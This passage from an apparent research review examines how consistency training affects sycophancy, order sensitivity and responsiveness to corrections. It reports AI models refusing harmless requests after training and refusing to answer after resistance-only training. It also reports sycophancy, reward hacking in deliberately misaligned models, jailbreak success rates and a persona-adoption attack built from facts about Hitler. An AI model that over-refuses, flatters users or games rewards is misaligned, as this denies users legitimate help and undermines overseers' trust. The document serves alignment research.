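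The method also improved the overall average and worst-order scores of Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, though not on every task. With four demonstrations, Gemma's average on a dialogue task fell from 71.4 to 60.7. The training takes little compute. For Llama 3 8B, it took 246 steps on one graphics processor.

### Rewarding correct answers under every order

Chu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their method, DGAO, has the model answer each question $j$ under eight orders. An answer's reward $R$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let $\bar R_j$ be the average reward for that question and $b$ the average over all questions in the batch. DGAO calculates two quantities:

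$$A_{\text{within}} = R - \bar R_j \qquad A_{\text{between}} = \bar R_j - b$$

The first favors correct answers over the model's other answers to the same question. The second favors questions that the model gets right under many orders, which Chu and colleagues treat as a measure of stability. A weight $\alpha$ combines them:

$$A = \alpha A_{\text{between}} + (1-\alpha) A_{\text{within}}$$

The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5. At that value, $\bar R_j$ cancels out and $A = (R - b)/2$, so the signal for an answer doesn't depend on how the model did under the question's other orders. Suppose a batch has two questions, and the model gets the first right under six of eight orders and the second under two:

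| Answer | $A$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ | $A$ with $\alpha = 0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, first question | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, first question | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Right, second question | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, second question | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the method rewards only correctness. Consistency can still improve, because a model that is right under more orders also gives the same answer more often. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the method does reward stability, but it encourages a wrong answer to the first question and discourages a right answer to the second. The results on SearchQA, where the model answers questions from five documents, fit this reading. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.8 increased consistency from 84.7% to 87.5% and lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 59.8%.

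The table shows accuracy and then consistency, in percent, for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Task | One order per question | Eight shuffled copies | DGAO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 film reviews, 16 demonstrations | 89.5 / 99.1 | 87.6 / 99.1 | 90.6 / 99.1 |
| GSM8K, 4 demonstrations | 22.9 / 56.8 | 14.4 / 58.0 | 23.2 / 58.5 |
| SearchQA, 5 documents | 58.7 / 81.2 | 56.3 / 86.5 | 62.5 / 84.7 |

DGAO avoids the loss of accuracy from shuffled copies, but its gains on the two tasks with demonstrations are small, including for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose consistency on GSM8K rose from 69.4% to 70.0%. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on SearchQA with DGAO took 0.85 GPU hours, about four times as long as ordinary training. DGAO adds no computation when the model answers.

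### Guaranteed and learned invariance

A trained model may stop ignoring order when the prompts change. After DGAO training, Llama 3.2 3B was 99.1% consistent on film reviews with 16 demonstrations, the number in its training prompts. With 32 demonstrations, consistency was 70.8%, almost exactly the same as after ordinary training. Choosing eight answers by coin toss would average 64% on the same measure. Accuracy also fell, to 58%, so the model performed worse on the longer prompts in general. Set-LLM or InvICL might lose accuracy on longer prompts too, but their answers still couldn't depend on the order.

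A model with that guarantee can't use order when it matters. When a user corrects a label from "positive" to "negative", an order-blind model receives both labels but has no information about which came last. If the reverse correction is equally common, training can't make the model right more than half the time on these corrections.

An order-blind model also cannot detect a change of rule within a prompt. Kossen and colleagues tested prompts in which the relation between inputs and labels changes partway through, to see whether models treat all the information in a prompt equally, as an idealized learner would. An order-blind model must treat it equally. If a user gives eight ordinary labels and then eight swapped ones, the model receives 16 demonstrations, half of which contradict the ordinary rule. By the calculation in the section on wrong labels, this looks like random labeling.

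A model trained to ignore order still receives the order and could in principle use it. But in DGAO's training data, a prompt has the same right answer in every order, so the data doesn't teach the model to recognize a correction.

### Marking what is unordered

A prompt doesn't have to be entirely ordered or entirely unordered. Set-LLM accepts a sequence of parts, each of which can be ordinary text or an unordered group. In this prompt, braces mark the groups:

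```
Label each review positive or negative.
{ review 1 | review 2 | review 3 }
My standards changed here. Give these more weight:
{ review 4 | review 5 | review 6 }
Now label this review:
```

The model can't detect the order of the reviews within a group, but it can detect which group came before the change. A correction could go in ordinary text after the group it corrects. Egressy and Stühmer suggest similar uses for sets of retrieved documents, but they tested only single groups of answer options, so nobody knows yet how well a model would handle this prompt.

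Marking demonstrations as unordered requires knowing where they came from. A developer who picked reviews from a pile can mark them as unordered, and a search program could do the same for its own results if it doesn't rank them. The earlier turns of a conversation should normally stay ordered. Numbering the members of a group ("Example 1", "Example 2") would reintroduce an order, and Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbers from one set of questions for this reason.

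If a developer forgets to mark a group as unordered, the model is only as sensitive to order as it would have been without the marking feature. Marking a sequence of corrections as unordered is worse, because the model never receives their order, which it needs, and can't detect that anything is missing. Software should therefore treat a prompt as ordered unless someone has marked it otherwise.

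## Does training for consistency make assistants less responsive?

*Consistency training* trains a model to answer two versions of a prompt the same way when they differ only in something it should ignore, such as the order of its demonstrations. Most research on consistency training studies a simpler distraction, in which a user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is A" and the model drops its correct answer to agree. Researchers call this habit of agreeing with users *sycophancy*. The remark is a *cue*, text that points to an answer without giving evidence for it.

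Consistency training works, but a model that learns to disregard users' remarks about the answer might also disregard their corrections and unusual rules. In two small models, the training left correct suggestions with about as little effect as wrong ones. Other kinds of training have made models better at resisting errors and at accepting good information, so the loss of responsiveness isn't inevitable.

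### Training on a pair of prompts

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) includes a training pair built on a simple sum. The clean prompt is the question "What is 2+2?" with two options, A for 5 and B for 4. The second prompt puts the remark "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the same question.

Consistency training on outputs has three steps:

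1. The model answers the clean prompt, say with "B".
2. The developer pairs that answer with the prompt that contains the remark.
3. Training adjusts the weights to make "B" more probable after the remark.

If $y$ is the model's answer to the clean prompt, made of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid p_{\text{cue}}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

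where $p_{\text{cue}}$ is the prompt with the remark and $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the remark has pushed the probability of "B" down to 0.3, the loss is 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11.

The model supplies its own targets, so nobody has to label the questions, and the targets match the model's current abilities. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

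Consistency training on activations compares the model's internal states instead of its answers. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the state of token $t$ after layer $l$, and let $h^0_{t,l}$ be the same state in the model before training. The loss is the average squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}} = \frac{1}{TL} \sum_{t,l} \bigl\| h_{t,l}(p_{\text{cue}}) - h^0_{t,l}(p_{\text{clean}}) \bigr\|^2$$

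The average covers all $L$ layers but only the $T$ tokens at the end that both prompts share, here the question and its options. The idea came from a test on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in which copying the clean states into the model while it processed a prompt with a remark raised the share of wrong suggestions it did not follow from 49% to 86%.

### Results on suggestions and rephrased prompts

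The table shows how often two models resisted a wrong suggestion, and their accuracy on MMLU without suggestions, in percent.

| Model and training | Resisted wrong suggestions | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, outputs | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activations | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, outputs | 79.5 | 82.3 |
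| Gemma 3 27B, activations | 80.1 | 83.3 |

Training on outputs removed almost a quarter of Gemini's failures but slightly lowered its accuracy. Training on activations gained Gemini only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. Gemma 3 had more room to improve and gained much more from both methods.

But the test used only wrong suggestions, so a model could score well either by weighing each one carefully or by ignoring them all. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much.

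Irpan and colleagues' results on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, give some reason for concern. Training Gemini on outputs cut the success rate of one collection of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered, in a set that look harmful, also fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. They expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix this.

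Rephrased prompts need a different method, because none of the phrasings is the clean version. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 phrasings, and if more than half of the answers agree, it is trained to give that answer for every phrasing. A second loss pulls the model's predictions for phrasings with minority or less confident answers toward its average prediction for the confident ones. On 11 datasets, the method raised agreement between phrasings by 11.6% on average and the F1 score by 8.9%. Most of the F1 gain came from the vote, which raised F1 by 8.4% without the second loss. The benefit usually carried over to other datasets, with higher F1 in 74 of 80 combinations of training and test data.

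### Why the training might remove too much

The worry about consistency training on cues is a short argument:

1. The training compares a model's answer after a cue with its answer without one.
2. A model that ignores every cue meets this objective completely.
3. Cues are sometimes right.
4. So the training may also remove influence that would have improved the answer.

The conclusion is tentative because a model can meet the objective without ignoring every cue. If every cue in the training data is wrong and the model's own answers are right, a model that resists only wrong cues does as well as one that ignores all cues, so researchers have to test which behavior a model learns. Ignoring every cue is probably easier to learn, because resisting only wrong cues requires the model to recognize right answers it didn't find itself.

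### Right and wrong suggestions on the same questions

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran this test on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained each model on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer as the cue. They compared two newer methods with training on outputs and training on activations. One, from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matches the model's attention patterns with and without the cue. The other, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it.

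The most telling comparison uses questions that a model, given no suggestion, got wrong both before and after training. Gupta and colleagues then suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. The table shows how often the model adopted the suggestion before and after training. The rates before training differ slightly between methods because each method has its own set of such questions.

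| Method | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Activations | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones in all eight cases. The gap between the two losses ranged from 2 points in one direction to 7 in the other.

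The models also hadn't learned a general lesson about suggestions, because the effect depended heavily on where the suggestion appeared. These are the reductions in how often Llama gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion:

| Method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
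| Activations | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Attention | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Rate matching | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

In training, the suggestion had always come before the question. After training on outputs, Llama followed suggestions late in the prompt more often than it had before training. Gupta and colleagues then trained on outputs with suggestions in all four places. This reduced the influence of suggestions at the end of the prompt by 55% for Llama and 93% for Gemma, but for Llama, the reduction for suggestions before the question was only about half as large as it had been. Correct suggestions still lost more influence than wrong ones.

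This seems to happen because the training weakens the influence of suggestions without teaching the models to judge them. A few attention heads carry a suggestion to the answer. Gupta and colleagues corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training by resetting these heads to the values they have without a suggestion. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

### Misleading demonstrations

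Gupta and colleagues also tested whether training on suggestions protects a model against bad demonstrations. They put the question itself among the worked examples, with a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models copied the wrong answer to questions they otherwise got right.

| Training | Gemma | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 43% |
| Outputs | 51% | 36% |
| Activations | 54% | 37% |
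| Attention | 49% | 39% |
| Rate matching | 33% | 25% |

Only rate matching produced a drop too large to attribute to chance. Even that result is doubtful for Gemma, which had developed a tendency to answer "D" and did so on 54% of questions without a cue. This tendency would reduce how often it chose cued wrong answers under other letters. On this evidence, resistance to suggestions carries over poorly to demonstrations, and most of any lost responsiveness presumably doesn't carry over either.

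Gautam and colleagues came closer to directly training a model to ignore demonstrations. A prompt full of biographical facts about one person can lead a model to speak as that person, including a dictator. The researchers took questions preceded by facts about Hitler and paired them with the model's own answers to the same questions without the facts. After training on the outputs in 200 such pairs, Gemma 3 27B stopped adopting identities from the facts, both for Hitler and for 43 other figures, some of them harmless. This protects well against an attack, but a user who pastes in facts about a friendly character may well want the model to play that character.

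### Suggestions from a reliable user

One can object that the models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment did nothing wrong. A cue carries no evidence by definition, so a model that gets a question right by following one is right only by luck. The training data support this objection. The suggestions were right for 239 of the 1,213 questions (20%), which is worse than picking one of four options at random, so it was correct for a model to learn to ignore them.

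But the same words can be evidence when they come from someone who knows the subject. Suppose a user answering four-option questions suggests the right option 80% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other three. A suggestion should then multiply the odds of the suggested option against any other by 0.8 / (0.2 / 3) = 12. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.40 and C 0.30, a suggestion of C should raise C to 0.84. If the model gives B 0.95 and C only 0.03, the same suggestion should raise C to 0.27, and the model should keep its answer.

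Gemma's results allow a rough estimate of what the training would cost this user. Before training, with the suggestion ahead of the options, Gemma adopted 62% of correct suggestions on questions it got wrong and about 48% of wrong suggestions on questions it got right. Training on outputs cut these rates to 6% and about 4%. Suppose Gemma can answer half of the questions without help, and a user's suggestions are right with probability $r$. Its accuracy before training is then

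$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 - 0.48(1 - r)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.62\,r$$

and the trained model's accuracy follows from the same formula with 0.04 and 0.06.

| Suggestions that are right | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 37% | 49% |
| 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 52% |

The training helps when the user is usually wrong, but it lowers accuracy by 18 points when the user is usually right. Such a reliable user would do better to ignore the trained model.

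Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by training on outputs that treat each suggestion as right 80% of the time, using the same rule for the odds. The effect weakened overall, but Gemma still lost more correct suggestions than wrong ones. However, the suggestions in the training data were still right only 20% of the time, so the new targets trained the model to trust an unreliable source. The prompts also didn't distinguish careful users from careless ones. A fairer test would show the model each user's record, for instance in earlier turns, and check whether it listens more to users who have been right.

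Another variant used the true answers to set the targets. The target was the model's own answer when that was right, and the correct answer when the model was wrong and the suggestion was right. The remaining questions were skipped. This didn't make either model selective. One reason may be that training a model to match a fixed target never shows it the alternative it should reject.

### Faults that are already consistent

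Consistency training takes its targets from the model itself, so it can also strengthen the model's faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One method trains on outputs and another on activations. The other five have the model produce its own training answers, for example by choosing the most confident of three answers or by revising a draft.

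Each model had one of four faults. Some exploited flaws in how a task was scored (reward hacking). Some gave harmful answers on many subjects after narrow training on bad advice (emergent misalignment). Some relied on accidental patterns in restaurant reviews, and others confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of runs in which the fault decreased, pooled over methods, and the average change in its frequency, in percentage points.

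| Fault | Runs with a decrease | Change, outputs | Change, activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Accidental patterns | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy increased here, whereas it had decreased in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with normally trained models, whose answers to clean prompts were rarely sycophantic. Their own models were sycophantic from the start, so the fault was often already in the targets. (In their example, the clean prompt contains no user's answer to agree with. Perhaps a model trained only to confirm answers says "that's right" even when there is nothing to confirm.)

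The explanation also suggests why training removes some faults and preserves others. A fault that comes and goes as the prompt changes will often be missing from the targets, so training removes it. A fault that appears under every version of the prompt is already consistent, so training preserves or strengthens it. For example, suppose the target is chosen by majority vote over answers to five phrasings. A fault that appears independently in 70% of answers wins the vote 84% of the time, so training on the winner makes it more common, while a fault that appears in 30% of answers wins only 16% of the time and becomes rarer.

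Africa and Mani's evidence for this explanation is incomplete. They compared the training answers from a small and a large Llama model, which differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This shows that reward hacking takes more varied forms, but it doesn't directly show that reward hacking disappears when the prompt changes. Training on the model's own answers without selecting among them reduced reward hacking about as reliably, though it didn't increase sycophancy. So choosing or revising answers seems to matter for sycophancy, while much of the improvement in reward hacking comes just from more training on the model's own text.

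The results are less alarming for ordinary assistants than for models in early training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but barely changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

Training on majority answers can make even a well-behaved assistant less responsive to unusual rules. Suppose a user's demonstrations swap "positive" and "negative", and a model follows the swap in 40% of its answers, depending on the wording of the instruction, which is plausible for a small model. The swap would win a majority vote over five wordings only 32% of the time, and a vote over 15 wordings only 21% of the time. Training on the majority answer would therefore make the model more consistent by teaching it to ignore the user's rule.

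### Training that needs the demonstrations

A developer can avoid this by choosing training tasks that a model can't solve without using the information in the prompt. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, researchers at Google removed the instructions from 22 classification datasets and replaced the labels with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters, so a model has to read the demonstrations. They drew the new labels from a set of about 30,000.

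The models became much better at following swapped labels, even though none of the training prompts contained them. Accuracy under the swapped rule rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-PaLM, 33.7 points for the 62-billion version and 34.0 points for the 540-billion version. This is good evidence that the training taught something more general than a set of new labels. But the models started far below chance and on average ended close to it, which means they had mostly stopped defaulting to the ordinary labels but did not reliably use the swapped ones.

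The effect on ordinary tasks depended on model size. With ordinary labels and instructions, the 540-billion-parameter model improved from 82.2% to 84.4%, while the 8-billion version fell from 63.9% to 57.6%. The researchers suspect that the small model had overfitted and lost some of its knowledge of what labels mean. The number of training datasets also mattered, since training on only one or two improved results with arbitrary labels but lowered them with ordinary ones.

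Symbol tuning trains a model to change its answers to match the labels in its examples (equivariance), while consistency training on cues trains it to keep its answers the same when the cues change (invariance), which it can do by ignoring what it is told. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the results, though no experiment has compared the two methods on the same models.

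### Training to resist and to accept

Models can also be trained for both skills at once. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small language models argue about trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or later led to. They then used pairs of better and worse replies as training data, split equally between pairs that rewarded keeping a right answer and pairs that rewarded giving up a wrong one.

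The test also had two halves. In one, the model had to keep a right answer when the other side argued for a wrong one. In the other, it had to accept a correction. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the three models.

| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| Resistance only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
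| Acceptance only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training only for resistance made the two models much worse at accepting corrections, and it didn't improve resistance in the larger one. Balanced training improved both resistance and acceptance in those models. In the third model, Mistral 7B, it raised resistance from 25% to 53% but lowered acceptance from 66% to 59%.

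Measuring only how much accuracy fell after a challenge would have hidden the damage done by training only for resistance. When asked "Are you sure?", the original 70-billion-parameter model fell from 73.1% accuracy to 40.1%. The model trained only for resistance lost just 0.4 points, but its accuracy was only 43.9% before the question. In some training runs, it had learned to refuse to answer.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that they could predict 96% of the balanced 8-billion-parameter model's choices from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. It switched when the alternative seemed more plausible. This is sensible for trivia, where the plausible answer is often right, but it would work poorly for a user's private rule, because calling a glowing review "negative" looks implausible even when the user means it. Balanced training on facts may therefore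 do little to help a model follow swapped labels, and a developer would need to include unusual rules among the things the model is trained to accept.

Gupta and colleagues describe another approach, in which Qian Wang and others used reinforcement learning to train models on cues that were right half the time, rewarding correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. The models kept their performance when the cue was right. Ignoring every cue no longer earned the highest reward, since a correct cue could help the model find the answer.

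### A paired test

A developer who trains for consistency should test both consistency and responsiveness on the same queries, because a flip rate alone doesn't distinguish a model that corrects its mistakes from one that gives up correct answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used about 760,000 controlled replays to challenge the answers of eleven frontier models. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any work.

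For demonstrations, a paired test could use four versions of each prompt:

1. The original, with eight ordinary demonstrations and a query whose ordinary label is known.
2. The same demonstrations in another order. The answer should stay the same.
3. The same demonstrations with every label swapped. The answer should follow the swap.
4. An exact repeat of the original, to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

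The main score would be the share of queries for which a model answers the first three versions correctly. Separate scores for reordering and swapping help find the cause of a failure, but averaging them can be misleading, as these hypothetical models show. All of them answer the original prompt correctly.

| Model | Right after reordering | Right after swapping | Right after both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
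| Ignores the demonstrations | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses on the changed prompts | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Fails both on the same queries | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fails each on different queries | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The first two models have the same average, although one is perfectly stable and the other answers at random. The last two have the same separate scores, but one gives a fully correct set of answers much more often.

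The test should also vary how the model receives the new information. Huang and Zhang found that gpt-5-mini's moral judgments moved by 38 points when a user stated the opposite view, but by only 5 when the user challenged them mildly without stating a view. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points, respectively. A model might likewise follow a label swap that the user states but miss one shown only in the demonstrations. Versions with one to seven swapped labels would also cover mistakes, as in the section on wrong labels.

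A developer should run the test before and after training, using label words and positions that the training didn't use. The test needn't be large. If training changes the outcome on 10% of 400 queries, the net change in the score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a four-point loss would be easy to detect.

There doesn't seem to be a published study that trains a model to ignore the order of its examples, or errors in them, and then tests whether it still follows a deliberate new rule. The result would probably depend on whether the training tasks require the examples. A model that can already label film reviews can meet the objective by ignoring the examples. If the training used arbitrary labels in shuffled orders, a model that ignored the examples could only guess, so it would have to learn to read them in any order.
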